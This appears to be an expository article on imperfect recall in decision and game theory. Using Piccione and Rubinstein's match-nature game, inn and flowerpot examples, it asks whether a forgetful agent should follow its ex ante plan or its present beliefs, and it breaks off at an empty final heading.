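# Forgetting in the middle of a plan: should a rational agent follow the plan or its present beliefs?

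## What is at issue when an agent forgets in the middle of a plan?

In game theory and decision theory, a decision problem has imperfect recall if the agent at some point no longer has information it once had. Theorists of rational choice have mostly set such problems aside. They usually assume an agent that works out the best plan, carries it out step by step, and forgets nothing along the way. But real people forget, and large organisations lose track of what their members know. An agent that forgets can have good grounds to trust its plan and yet judge, from its present beliefs, that it should do something else. Game theorists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether it should follow the plan or its present beliefs, and the answer depends a good deal on what the agent has forgotten and when it asks the question.

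Suppose Maria spends a weekend in March reading the small print of two pension funds. She decides to move her savings into the older fund in December, when the transfer window opens. By December she has forgotten the small print. She remembers what she decided, and that she was careful about it, but she has only two brochures in front of her, and going by those she would pick the newer fund. She still wants a decent income in old age, as she did in March, and she has no time to read everything again.

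Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, mention a case with the same structure: someone receives a report too detailed to memorise, but can keep in mind the conclusion about what to do later. The philosopher Luca Ferrero discusses how past decisions can guide such a person. As Ferrero (2010) argues in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, she may be unable to give any explicit reason for her act except that she decided on it, and can still defer to the occasion when she made the decision and had the reasons in view. (Her memory of deciding is also part of what she now knows. So "follow the plan" and "act on your present beliefs" may be less far apart than they look, at least for someone who remembers the plan.)

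Maria has forgotten facts about the world. People also forget their own actions, as when a man hides a spare key under one of two flowerpots and a month later cannot remember which. In Lambert, Marple and Shoham's (2018) account of imperfect recall, a player may forget information about the moves of nature or of other players, or about their own earlier actions.

Forgetting the plan is different from forgetting the act. If the man remembers that he planned to use the left pot, he can work out where the key is without remembering putting it there. If he has forgotten the plan too, he has to search. Game theorists usually assume that an agent remembers its plan whatever else it forgets. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, treats this as close to part of what having a plan means. On this view, an agent that observes no departure from its plan believes that there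 has been none. This is a substantial assumption, and several disputes in the field depend on it.

### Trees, information sets and plans

A decision tree is the standard way to write down such a problem. It starts from a single point, the root, and branches wherever the agent or chance makes a move. Each endpoint has a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. For example, a driver has to cross a river. Chance determines whether the bridge is open (probability 3/4) or closed (1/4), and the driver then chooses the bridge or the tunnel. Her payoff from choosing the bridge is 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while her payoff from the tunnel is 6 either way.

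An information set is a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to act. If the driver has heard no traffic news, "at the junction, bridge open" and "at the junction, bridge closed" belong to one information set. A plan, or strategy, is a rule that fixes what the agent will do at every information set, including those it will never reach if it keeps to the rule. The agent cannot plan to act differently in situations it will be unable to tell apart, so "bridge if open, tunnel if closed" is not a plan for a driver without news.

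The ex ante value of a plan is its expected payoff at the root, before anything has happened. It is the sum of the payoffs at the endpoints, each multiplied by the probability of ending there under the plan. Without news, "take the bridge" is worth 3/4 × 10 = 7.5 and "take the tunnel" is worth 6. If the driver hears the news at breakfast and remembers it, she can take the bridge when it is open and the tunnel when it is closed, and this plan is worth 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9. If she hears the news but forgets it before the junction, her best plan is again worth 7.5.

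The driver who remembers the news has perfect recall, and the driver who forgets it has imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define these terms using the agent's "experience", the sequence of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken. A problem has perfect recall if any two situations in the same information set come with the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise. An experience includes only what the agent knew when it had a choice to make, so suppose the driver is choosing between tea and coffee when she hears the news on the radio. The forgetful driver reaches the junction with one of two experiences, "heard that it was open" or "heard that it was closed", and can no longer tell which.

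Absentmindedness is the special case in which the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the same choice. For example, a patient looking at her pill bottle may be unsure whether she has taken today's pill. In the tree, one information set then contains two situations on the same path. Agents can also forget without being absentminded. *What You Earn from What You Learn*, a 2026 paper on the value of information, rules out absentmindedness throughout but still lets the agent forget which information sets it visited and which actions it chose.

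Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, build on work by the game theorist Klaus Ritzberger and break perfect recall into separate conditions: the player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and has a past, present and future in an unambiguous order. The patient with the pill bottle violates the condition on order, because she may have been in the same situation before.

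Forgetting of this kind does not require a failure of memory in the psychological sense. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a traveller on a highway may have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still be unable to infer that he is now at the seventeenth.

### Why this is not the problem of changing preferences

Economists already had a theory of how changing preferences can disrupt plans. In 1956 Robert Strotz studied agents who rank the outcomes differently when they carry out a plan than when they made it. The oldest illustration is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive. He knew that hearing them would make him want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, Strotz treated such an agent as a collection of selves, none of which controls the others, and looked for plans that form an equilibrium among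 them.

The conflict in these cases comes from lost information rather than changed preferences. Payoffs occur only at the endpoints of the tree, and the agent values each endpoint the same from beginning to end. The driver at the junction wants exactly what she wanted at breakfast, and if she could recall the traffic news, she would agree with her earlier self about everything. Ulysses on the mast, by contrast, still knows all that he knew on deck, and more facts would not help him.

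So the usual argument about Ulysses, over whose preferences should count, does not arise here, and the later self cannot be described as weak-willed or tempted. Any authority the earlier plan has over a forgetful agent must come from something else, perhaps the better information behind it or the way it coordinates the agent's choices at different times. Ferrero draws a related distinction between decisions and precommitments. A precommitment adds something foreign to the later choice, such as a rope or a penalty, whereas a decision, when all goes well, guides the later self without changing the merits of the case.

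Ordinary learning is not the problem either. People often depart from their first intention when they receive news, but a complete plan already includes an instruction for each piece of news that might arrive. A driver who plans to take the bridge unless it is closed, and takes the tunnel when she hears that it is, is following her plan.

### What perfect recall guarantees

A plan is time consistent if an agent following it never reaches a point where it has reason to prefer another plan for the remainder. At each information set the agent can reach under the plan, we assign the agent the beliefs that the plan and the chance probabilities support, then compare the expected payoff of carrying on with that of every alternative continuation. The plan fails if any alternative does better at any of these information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that this test is demanding. An agent comparing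 whole continuations supposes that it can now settle all its later behaviour, which they call naive if the agent knows that it may revise the plan again.

With perfect recall, a plan is optimal ex ante if and only if it is time consistent. The reason for this well-known result also shows where forgetting causes problems.

Suppose an agent with perfect recall is following an optimal plan and finds a better continuation at some information set. Because the agent will remember having been at this point, it can reach the later information sets that follow this one only through it. The agent could therefore have included the better continuation in its plan from the start without changing what it does elsewhere. The revised plan would have had a higher ex ante value, so the original plan was not optimal.

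Conversely, a time-consistent plan is optimal ex ante. Apart from outcomes that chance settles before the agent can act, the ex ante value of any plan is the average of its values at the points where the agent makes its first choice, weighted by the probability of reaching each point. Chance alone determines these probabilities. A time-consistent plan does as well as possible at each point, so no other plan can have a higher average.

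An agent with perfect recall therefore never has to choose between its best plan and its present beliefs, since acting well on those beliefs is a way of carrying out the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein list several questions that do not matter for such an agent, including whether there is a separate planning stage, whether the agent can change its strategy along the way, and whether it can change it a second time. Theorists could leave these questions unanswered for decades because the answers did not affect what the agent should do.

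The forgetful driver's best plan is to take the bridge, which is worth 7.5. Suppose she has just heard that the bridge is closed. Given this news, taking the tunnel is worth 6 and her own plan is worth 0, so her plan fails the test. But the argument fails at the next step, because she could not have included this improvement in her original plan. She reaches the junction having forgotten whether the news was good or bad, so an instruction to take the tunnel there would apply in both cases. It would gain 6 in a quarter of cases and lose 4 in the other three quarters, lowering the ex ante value from 7.5 to 6.

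### How forgetful players left game theory and came back

Forgetful players have appeared in game theory from the start, as teams. In their founding book of 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern discussed bridge, where North and South are partners but see different cards. As Battigalli recounts, they proposed treating the partnership as a single player. When the turn passes from North to South, this player "forgets" North's hand and "remembers" South's. The partners' conventional bidding signals then become part of this player's overall strategy.

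Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. He described perfect recall as the condition that the rules of the game allow each player to remember everything he knew and chose at his previous moves, a description Bonanno (2004) quotes in *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games*. Battigalli and Generoso (2021) object in *Information Flows and Memory in Games* that rules can hardly stop anyone from remembering what he saw, since memory belongs to the player and not to the game. In their view, an information set in the standard model conflates the information that reached the player with the information he kept.

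Four years after Kuhn, J. R. Isbell generalised the team reading. His decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation may have imperfect recall because its agents cannot communicate, or because head office has to keep its instructions simple.

In a 1975 article, Reinhard Selten argued that game theory deals with absolutely rational decision makers, whose powers of reasoning and memory are unlimited, so any game among individuals (as opposed to teams) must have perfect recall. Most of the field followed him. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, published in 2014, describes the assumption as standard in much of the literature. However, Ritzberger concluded in *Perfect Recall* that rationality does not by itself imply perfect recall, because it does not imply that a player's information sets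 come in a definite order. He thought that where they do have such an order, one can argue that the rest of perfect recall follows. Even if Selten was right about ideal agents, one may still ask what an agent should do when it reasons faultlessly but has a bad memory.

Piccione and Rubinstein reopened the subject in 1997 by asking that question about a single decision maker with no opponents. A symposium of replies appeared alongside their article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and most of the positions people now defend go back to it. The applications have since widened. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists teams that cannot communicate, games so large that a program must discard information to compress them, and a medical AI system that must delete what it learned about blood donors it turned down.

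### Before and after forgetting

"What should a forgetful agent do?" can mean two quite different things, depending on the moment at which the agent asks.

At breakfast the driver still knows that the bridge is closed. She knows more than she did when she made her plan, but she also knows that she will forget it. The plan now looks wrong to her, and she is right that the tunnel would be better today. However, she will choose the route only after she has forgotten about the closure. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent has no external device for keeping track of what it would otherwise forget, so she cannot leave herself a note or use a commitment device to rule out the bridge in advance.

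By the time she reaches the junction, she has forgotten. She knows less than she did at breakfast, and nothing about the plan looks wrong to her. She thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the bridge is open, so she takes it. A different kind of conflict can also arise at this later moment. In December, for example, Maria suspects that her earlier self knew better, and she has to decide how much weight to give a conclusion whose reasons she has forgotten against the brochures in her hand.

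An argument that settles one of these cases may not apply to the other. Advice to trust one's better-informed earlier self makes sense for Maria but not for the driver at breakfast, who is better informed now than when she planned. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, raise the same issue by distinguishing two standards for judging a strategy. The player either commits to a strategy before the game starts or may reconsider and switch at each information set. The two standards agree in games of perfect recall but can disagree in other games.

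The driver's case is simple in one respect, because choosing tea or coffee at breakfast makes no difference to how she crosses the river. She can do nothing useful at breakfast with what she knows. The problem is harder when the agent also has a choice that matters before it forgets. In the match-nature game, for example, the agent sees a chance event and may stop or continue, but it forgets what it saw if it continues.

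## How can the best plan look wrong later if only memory changes?

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the match-nature game in a 1997 article, and Halpern and Pass named it in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022). Chance goes left or right, each with probability 1/2, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop and receive 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and must guess L or R. If chance went left, L yields 3 and R yields −6. If chance went right, L yields −2 and R yields 4.

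A plan for this game has three instructions: what to do after seeing left, what to do after seeing right, and what to guess. The guess has only one instruction because the agent will no longer know which way chance went. With two options for each instruction, there are eight plans.

| After left | After right | Guess | Payoff if chance goes left | Payoff if chance goes right | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
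| stop | continue | R | 2 | 4 | **3** |
| continue | stop | L | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| stop | stop | L | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| stop | stop | R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| continue | continue | L | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| stop | continue | L | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| continue | continue | R | −6 | 4 | −1 |
| continue | stop | R | −6 | 2 | −2 |

The best plan is to stop after left, continue after right and guess R. Tossing a coin at any point would not improve it. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that an agent that is not absentminded can always do at least as well without randomizing as with it.

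An agent with a good memory would continue in both cases and guess correctly each time, for an average of 3.5. The forgetful agent's single guess can be right for only one of the two cases, so it does best to stop in the other. Stopping after left gives up 1 (2 instead of 3) half the time, which lowers the average by 0.5, while stopping after right gives up 2 half the time, which lowers it by 1. The best plan is therefore to stop after left, so forgetting lowers the agent's average by 0.5.

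### What the agent thinks after seeing left

Suppose the agent has adopted the best plan and chance goes left. Under the plan, it should stop, for a payoff of 2. But at that point, continuing and guessing L would yield 3. The agent now prefers a different plan for the remainder, so the best plan is not time consistent.

The agent has no such complaint anywhere else. If chance moves right, the plan gives it 4, the most it could get. When it has to guess, it can infer that it would have continued only after seeing chance move right, so it confidently guesses R.

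The runner-up plan has the same problem in the other case. An agent that has seen left is now content with its 3, but one that has seen right gets 2 and would rather continue and guess R for 4. To satisfy the agent in both cases, a plan would have to give it 3 after left and 4 after right. That requires guessing L after left and R after right, but the agent cannot tell the two cases apart when it guesses. So all eight plans fail the test, and so would a randomised guess.

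Like the driver who hears that the bridge is closed, the agent could not have included this improvement in its original plan, because the same guess has to serve after right as well. Planning to continue and guess L would gain 1 when chance goes left and lose 6 when it goes right, lowering the ex ante value from 3 to 0.5. An agent that has seen left knows that chance did not go right, so it leaves the loss of 6 out of its calculation. If it could switch to L after left and still guess R after right, it would average 3.5, exactly what a good memory would bring. But as Halpern and Pass point out, this combination makes different moves at two points in the same information set, so it is not a strategy for this game at all. (Whether an agent that has seen left can or should act on its preference is a separate question.)

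The conflict remains even if the agent can refuse the game. In a variant by Battigalli, the agent can take 3 at the start instead of playing. If it plays, it can leave with 2 after seeing chance's move, or go on and guess. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one pays nothing. The best plan is to play, leave after left, and guess R after right, which is worth 4. Since 4 is more than 3, the agent should play, even though it can foresee disliking its plan half the time.

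All this assumes that the agent remembers its plan when it guesses. In the original game, an agent that forgot its plan could work it out again, because there is only one best plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after right to −6 for L and 3 for R, which makes the game symmetric. Two plans now tie at 2.5, one guessing L and the other guessing R. An agent that has forgotten which one it chose has an even chance of getting 3 or −6, for an expected payoff of −1.5. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop in both cases and get 2.

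### When forgetting does no such harm

The man with the flowerpots from the previous section has also forgotten something, but he has no conflict with his plan. Suppose the left pot is dry and the right one is damp, so the key rusts if he hides it on the right. Finding the key is worth 2 if he hid it on the left and 1 if he hid it on the right, and not finding it is worth 0. His best plan is to hide it on the left and look there, and he can carry it out as long as he remembers the plan.

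His inferior plan, "hide right, look right", also fails the test. When he is about to hide the key, he can see that changing both steps would be better. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem of this form and note that the result depends on letting the agent revise all the remaining steps. If he could change only one step at a time, he would find no improvement, because hiding the key on the left doesn't help if he is going to look on the right.

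Their Proposition 2, which generalises the flowerpot case, is that a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, provided that the agent is not absentminded and the problem meets one further condition. If the agent cannot tell two situations apart and their histories first diverged at a move of chance, it must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. In Battigalli's simpler wording, the agent always remembers what it knew about chance moves but may forget its own choices.

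The proof builds on the argument for perfect recall. An agent that finds a better continuation at some information set X could have planned it from the start, unless a later instruction also applies when the agent never passes through X. The guess in the match-nature game is such an instruction.

An agent may be able to reach a later information set either through X or by a route that avoids X. Under the condition, the two routes cannot have diverged at a move of chance, because only one includes X. They must have diverged at one of the agent's own choices. A plan without randomisation makes only one choice there, so the agent can arrive by only one of the routes. The plan's instruction at the later information set therefore never has to cover both. The agent could have included the improvement in the original plan, so that plan was not optimal.

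Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes Proposition 2 as a result about "occurrence memory", where the agent recalls everything it observed but may forget what it did. Piccione and Rubinstein's condition is slightly weaker, because it does not cover situations that diverged at the agent's own choice.

### A-loss recall

Kaneko and Kline had already described a broader class of harmless forgetting in 1995, which they called A-loss recall. In a problem with A-loss recall, whenever the agent cannot tell two situations apart, either its past moves are the same in both or it chose different actions at the same earlier information set on the way to them. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016) write in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* that each loss of memory "can be traced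 back" to the player's forgetting its own previous actions.

This also lets the agent forget some of what it observed. Suppose a hiker comes to a fork where the left path leads past a church and the right path past a mill. By evening she has forgotten both the path she took and the landmark she saw. She has lost an observation, so she lacks occurrence memory. But she could have seen the church only by going left, and if she remembers planning to go left, she can infer that she took that path and saw the church.

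Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, prove a general version of this point. Leaving randomisation aside, an agent with A-loss recall can plan exactly the same courses of action as one with perfect memory. Once it has settled on a plan, the situations that can arise within any one information set all share the same record of its own moves, so the plan makes up for the missing memory. The best plan is therefore worth as much to this agent as to one that forgets nothing.

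Kline's *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) showed that A-loss recall is the weakest condition on memory that guarantees the optimal plans and the time-consistent plans are the same. Whenever it fails, the two differ for some payoffs.

The match-nature game does not have A-loss recall. The two routes to the guess split at chance's move, and the agent continues on both, so remembering its own choices would not tell it which route it took.

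The best plan looks wrong later only for some payoffs. Suppose the tree is the same, but the payoff for R after left is 3.5 instead of −6. The agent can now continue in both cases and always guess R, getting 3.5 after left and 4 after right. It could not do better in either case, so it has no reason to revise its plan. It still forgets the chance outcome, but that outcome no longer affects what it should guess.

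### A bad plan can pass the test

In the match-nature game, the best plan fails the test of time consistency. A plan can also pass the test without being the best, as Piccione and Rubinstein show in their Example 6. The following story has the same structure, with payoffs chosen for illustration.

A coin toss determines whether a rider reaches the Red Inn or the Blue Inn first. At each inn she can stop for the night or ride on, and if she passes the first, she comes to the other. She can see which inn she is at but cannot remember whether she has already passed the other one. Stopping at the first inn is worth 4. Stopping at the second is worth 0, because she finds the gate locked. Riding past both gets her home late, which is worth 3.

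Her best plan is to stop at any inn she reaches, because she will then always stop at the first one, which is worth 4. Riding past both is worth 3. Stopping at only one, say the Red Inn, is worth 2, because half the time it will be the second inn.

Suppose the rider has nevertheless adopted the plan of riding past both, and now finds herself at the Red Inn. Under this plan she passes the Red Inn on every journey, first on half of them and second on the other half, so she gives each possibility probability 1/2. She can compare her options:

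- Keeping to the plan is worth 3.
- Stopping here is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.
- Riding on but stopping at the Blue Inn is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

She has no reason to change her plan. The same is true at the Blue Inn, so the plan is time consistent even though it is worth 1 less than the best plan. The best plan is also time consistent. A rider who intends to stop at either inn can infer that she is at the first one, where stopping is worth 4 and riding on is worth at most 3.

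With perfect recall, a time-consistent plan has to be optimal because chance alone determines how likely the agent is to reach each point where it might make its first decision. Here the rider may make either her first or her second decision at each inn, and her own plan affects which is more likely. She would have had to adopt the better plan before setting out, because by the time she reconsiders at the Red Inn, she may already have ridden past the Blue Inn, too late to benefit from the change.

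This problem violates the condition in Proposition 2 even though nothing at either inn reveals how the coin landed. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that an agent in this position can still gain and lose information about chance, depending on its plan. If the rider plans to ride past the Red Inn and stop at the Blue Inn, then on reaching the Red Inn she knows it came first, because otherwise she would have stopped at the Blue Inn. If she then reaches the Blue Inn, she no longer knows which inn came first.

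The rider's best plan is worth 4 with or without perfect memory. Forgetting hurts her only if she starts with the wrong plan and relies on the test to correct it. Kline gives an example in which the test is even more misleading. He uses a stricter version, called sequential equilibrium, which also checks choices at information sets that the plan would not reach. The only plan that passes is worth 3/2, while another plan is worth 2. Kline explains that the test requires the agent to do as well as possible in the remainder of the problem, which need not mean doing as well as possible in the problem as a whole.

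### Which kinds of forgetting matter

The harmful kind of forgetting in the match-nature game is what *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls "signal loss", as distinct from A-loss. In signal loss, the player is not absentminded but has lost something it observed and cannot trace the loss to a forgotten action. Signal loss can make the best plan look wrong to an agent that still has the information.

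The rider loses track of the order of the inns. She violates one of the three conditions for perfect recall that Schlegel and Sun list, which requires an unambiguous past, present and future, because the Red Inn comes before the Blue Inn on some journeys and after it on others. She is not absentminded, since she never comes to the same inn twice. Optimality and time consistency can also conflict when an agent is absentminded, even in problems without chance.

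If an agent is not absentminded, its best plan can look wrong later only when there is a chance move. Without chance, any two routes to the same information set must diverge at one of the agent's own choices, so the agent has A-loss recall. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) reach a matching conclusion about the value lost through forgetting. They compare the best plan's value with what the agent could get if it remembered everything it once knew, and show that for a single agent, absentmindedness and chance moves fully account for any loss.

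Restoring a memory is different from supplying new information. In one of their examples, the best plan is worth 2/3. Perfect recall raises this to 3/2, while telling the agent chance's move, which it never knew, raises it to 2. In the match-nature game, the two have the same effect because the agent saw chance's move before forgetting it.

The value of memory depends on the payoffs, but the tree limits it. *What You Earn from What You Learn* shows how to calculate the largest factor by which memory could multiply an agent's best value, across all nonnegative payoffs. For the tree of the match-nature game, this factor is 2, reached when a correct guess has payoff 1 and every other outcome, including stopping, has payoff 0. An agent that remembers then always gets 1, while one that forgets gets 1/2 on average.

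Signal loss also makes the best plan harder to find. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that efficient methods exist for a single player with A-loss recall. Even without absentmindedness, however, the general problem is NP-hard, and NP-hard problems are widely believed to have no efficient general method. They also prove that one can convert any problem without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with A-loss recall, though the new tree may be exponentially larger.

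One of their techniques is to change the order of the agent's moves, which works on the match-nature game. Suppose the agent chooses its guess before chance moves, and then forgets which guess it chose. It sees chance go left or right and decides whether to stop or to let the guess stand. The eight plans and their values are unchanged, but now the agent has forgotten only its own action, so the problem has A-loss recall. If chance goes left, the agent remembers that its plan was to guess R, realises that continuing would yield −6, and is content to stop for 2. In the original order, the agent had not yet guessed when it saw chance go left, so it could imagine guessing L instead.

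## Should the agent revise the plan while it still knows what it will forget?

In the match-nature game, the agent's plan is to stop and take 2 if it sees chance go left. When it does see this, it would rather continue and guess L, which yields 3. It still knows which way chance went, but it will forget as soon as it continues. Should it change its plan before it continues?

There is a good case for revising the plan. The agent now knows which way chance went, which it did not know when it planned, and its goals have not changed. If it had known from the start that chance would go left, it would have planned to continue and guess L. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that an agent that can wait to decide until it has seen chance's move can choose a better guess than one that decides in advance. It would average 3.5 instead of 3. The agent will also never be better placed to decide, because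 by the time it guesses it will have forgotten which way chance went.

### What the later self will do

However, the agent makes its guess later, when it cannot observe any departure from the original plan, and Battigalli asks how it can plan now to change that guess. Suppose the agent sees left, resolves to guess L, and continues. It then forgets that chance went left, and because it cannot observe that it changed its mind, it assumes it is still following the original plan. Under that plan it would have continued only after right, so it concludes that chance went right, guesses R, and receives a payoff of −6.

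Stopping would have yielded 2, so the agent gets 8 less by revising. An agent that revises like this whenever it sees left gets −6 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of −1. It would do better to ignore chance's move and always stop.

Battigalli finds the objection even more compelling when the decision maker is a team. Suppose Ana sees chance's move and decides whether to continue, and Ben, who has not seen it, makes the guess. They have agreed on the best plan. If chance goes left and Ana continues, Ben will infer that chance went right. She cannot tell him otherwise, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

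A single agent that allows for its own habit of revising lowers its average payoff by 0.5 and is still tempted to revise. If it knows that it always continues after left, reaching the guess no longer shows that chance went right. Both moves are equally likely, so guessing L is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0.5, and guessing R is worth −1. The agent should therefore guess L. But if it foresees this guess after right, it will stop there, since 2 is better than −2. The result is the runner-up plan (continue after left, stop after right, guess L), which is worth 2.5 and also looks wrong to the agent half the time.

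### Constrained time consistency

The usual test of time consistency lets an agent that has seen left imagine any plan from there on, including a guess that it cannot bring about. Battigalli proposes a weaker test, constrained time consistency. At each information set that the agent can reach under its plan, it considers whether a different action would be better, while expecting to follow the original plan at every other information set that the plan could have reached. It may imagine new behaviour only at information sets that the plan rules out. The plan passes if no deviation judged this way has a higher expected payoff.

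The best plan for the match-nature game passes this test. Under this plan, the agent can reach the guess after right, so after left it must expect that it would guess R if it continued. Continuing would therefore yield −6, which is less than the 2 it gets by stopping.

The plan of stopping in both cases fails. Under this plan the agent never reaches the guess, so after left it can imagine continuing and guessing L for 3. Battigalli allows this because an agent that finds itself somewhere its plan rules out will know that it has abandoned the plan, and the deviation may then signal that it has adopted a new one. He says only that the agent may hope for this, and the hope seems optimistic in the match-nature game. The agent would be just as surprised to find itself guessing after right as after left, so its surprise could not show which guess to make.

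Still, more bad plans would pass the test if it held the guess fixed here too. Suppose the agent plans to stop in both cases and to toss a coin if it ever has to guess. With the coin toss held fixed, continuing is worth −1.5 after left and 1 after right, so stopping is better in both cases. This plan is modified multiself consistent, meaning that the agent cannot gain by changing its action on this occasion alone. Battigalli proves that a plan is constrained time consistent if and only if it remains modified multiself consistent whatever the agent would do at the information sets it never reaches. The coin-toss plan fails this requirement, because replacing the coin toss with L would make continuing after left worthwhile.

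His main positive result is that every optimal plan is constrained time consistent. When the agent is not absentminded, the reason is the same as under perfect recall. The test allows the agent to change only one action and what it does at points the original plan never reaches, so the agent could have included any such improvement in the original plan without affecting other routes through the tree.

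With perfect recall, constrained time consistency is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. An agent that remembers deviating from the plan can never mistake its situation for one the plan would have produced, so it is free to revise everything that follows.

A plan can also pass the constrained test without being optimal. The runner-up plan passes, because an agent that has seen right must expect to guess L, and continuing would then yield −2. Of the eight plans for the match-nature game, only the optimal plan and the runner-up pass, and the test does not rank the first, worth 3, above the second, worth 2.5. The inferior plan for the flowerpots, "hide right, look right", also passes, because the man may change only one step at a time. The ordinary test rejects that plan, so the constrained test, which is weaker, misses a mistake here.

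Battigalli defends his test on the view that a plan both gives the agent instructions and coordinates its expectations at different moments. An agent about to guess relies on the plan to infer what it did earlier. In the same way, an agent that has just seen left should rely on the plan to predict what it will do later.

### Orders without reasons

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams whose members cannot communicate well enough. But they argue that an agent that cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an instruction. In their example, a field officer can see the battlefield but the artillery officer cannot. The field officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to send a message about whether to open fire. They compare the field officer to the person who remembers only the conclusion of a long report.

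If the agent in the match-nature game has this kind of memory, it can see that chance went left, form the intention to guess L, and continue. It forgets what it saw but still intends to guess L, so it gets 3. The model excludes external reminders such as notes, but an intention is not external.

People often remember a decision after forgetting the reason for it. The driver who hears at breakfast that the bridge is closed may have forgotten the news by the time she reaches the junction, yet remember that she decided to take the tunnel today. If she can rely on that memory, she does as well as if she had remembered the news.

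Piccione and Rubinstein object that the standard model leaves open whether a forgetful agent can do this. They do not claim that every such agent can. They see many possible cases between an agent that controls all its future behaviour and one that controls only its current action, and they regard Battigalli's agent as one of these intermediate cases. They had already written in their original article that a complete model should specify how far the agent can use what it knows after seeing chance's move to influence its later guess.

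### Does remembering the new plan change the problem?

In a 1997 article, Joseph Halpern objected that an agent that remembers its new plan knows more than the game allows. Halpern and Pass develop the point using the match-nature game, whose tree puts "continued after left" and "continued after right" in one information set. If the agent plans to guess L after left and R after right, and knows what it intends, then finding that it intends to guess L lets it infer that it saw left. The information set then no longer describes what the agent knows.

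The same is true of the artillery officer. If he knows that his colleague orders fire only when the enemy is at the ford, he can infer from the order that the enemy is there. An order usually reveals much less than a full description. If the enemy could be in any of a hundred places and there are only two possible orders, he may learn very little. In the match-nature game, however, chance has only two moves and each calls for a different guess, so remembering the intention is as good as remembering the fact.

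Halpern and Pass conclude that revising the plan is meaningless if the agent will not remember the revision, and that if it will remember, it faces a different but related game. Battigalli similarly holds that if the agent can change its later beliefs, the model should show this explicitly, and the decision problem would then be different.

This settles what follows from the tree as drawn, where the agent cannot later act on what it saw, but it does not show that real people are in that position. The officer and the person with the report may face a different tree, in which it makes sense to revise.

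The standard treatment also makes the odd assumption that the agent remembers the plan it made before the game but not the one it made a moment before continuing. The older plan already lets the agent infer, when it comes to guess, that chance went right. In their work on computational games, Halpern and Pass ask in what sense the two situations then belong to the same information set. They answer that a model of forgetting has to state whether the agent knows its plan and whether it would remember changing it.

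One can still defend treating the two plans differently. An agent that forgot the original plan could work it out again. It could not work out the revision without knowing that chance went left, which it has forgotten, so it can follow the revision only if it remembers it directly. This defence fails when several plans tie for best, as in the symmetric version of the game.

### Building reconsideration into the game

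Halpern and Pass show how to include the opportunity to revise in the game itself. They call the result a reconsideration game and construct it as follows:

1. Before each of the agent's choices, add a chance move.
2. With probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, the agent gets no opportunity to reconsider and chooses as in the original game.
3. With probability ε, the agent may reconsider, and it remembers whatever plan it then adopts. For simplicity, it can reconsider only once.
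4. Put the situations that follow reconsideration in different information sets from the corresponding situations without it.

In the match-nature game, this gives four cases. (An opportunity to reconsider at the guess itself would make no difference, so the table omits it.)

| Chance goes | May the agent reconsider? | Probability | Best course | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | no | (1 − ε)/2 | stop | 2 |
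| left | yes | ε/2 | continue, guess L | 3 |
| right | no | (1 − ε)/2 | continue, guess R | 4 |
| right | yes | ε/2 | continue, guess R | 4 |

The average payoff is 3 + ε/2, or 3.01 if the agent may reconsider in one game out of fifty. The agent can adopt the whole table as its plan before the game starts and will never want to depart from it. Stopping after left in one case and continuing in the other is consistent, because the agent can tell whether it has had an opportunity to reconsider.

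The original conflict reappears if the agent must act the same way in both cases. Halpern and Pass use this requirement to define an equilibrium in the spirit of Piccione and Rubinstein's argument. A plan for the original game qualifies if, as ε shrinks towards zero, an agent that reconsiders acts the same as one that does not. No plan for the match-nature game qualifies because, however small ε is, an agent that can reconsider after left will continue, while one that cannot will stop.

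This result depends on the agent remembering its new plan. Halpern and Pass also describe a version in which the agent can change only its present action and does not remember the change. The tree stays the same, but all the guesses now belong to one information set. If the agent reconsiders after left, it knows that it would guess R, so it stops. The best plan survives reconsideration, as Battigalli said it should. The two sides can therefore agree on the tree and on how to calculate the best plan, but they differ over whether an agent that has reconsidered can later tell that it did.

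### Ex ante and interim equilibrium

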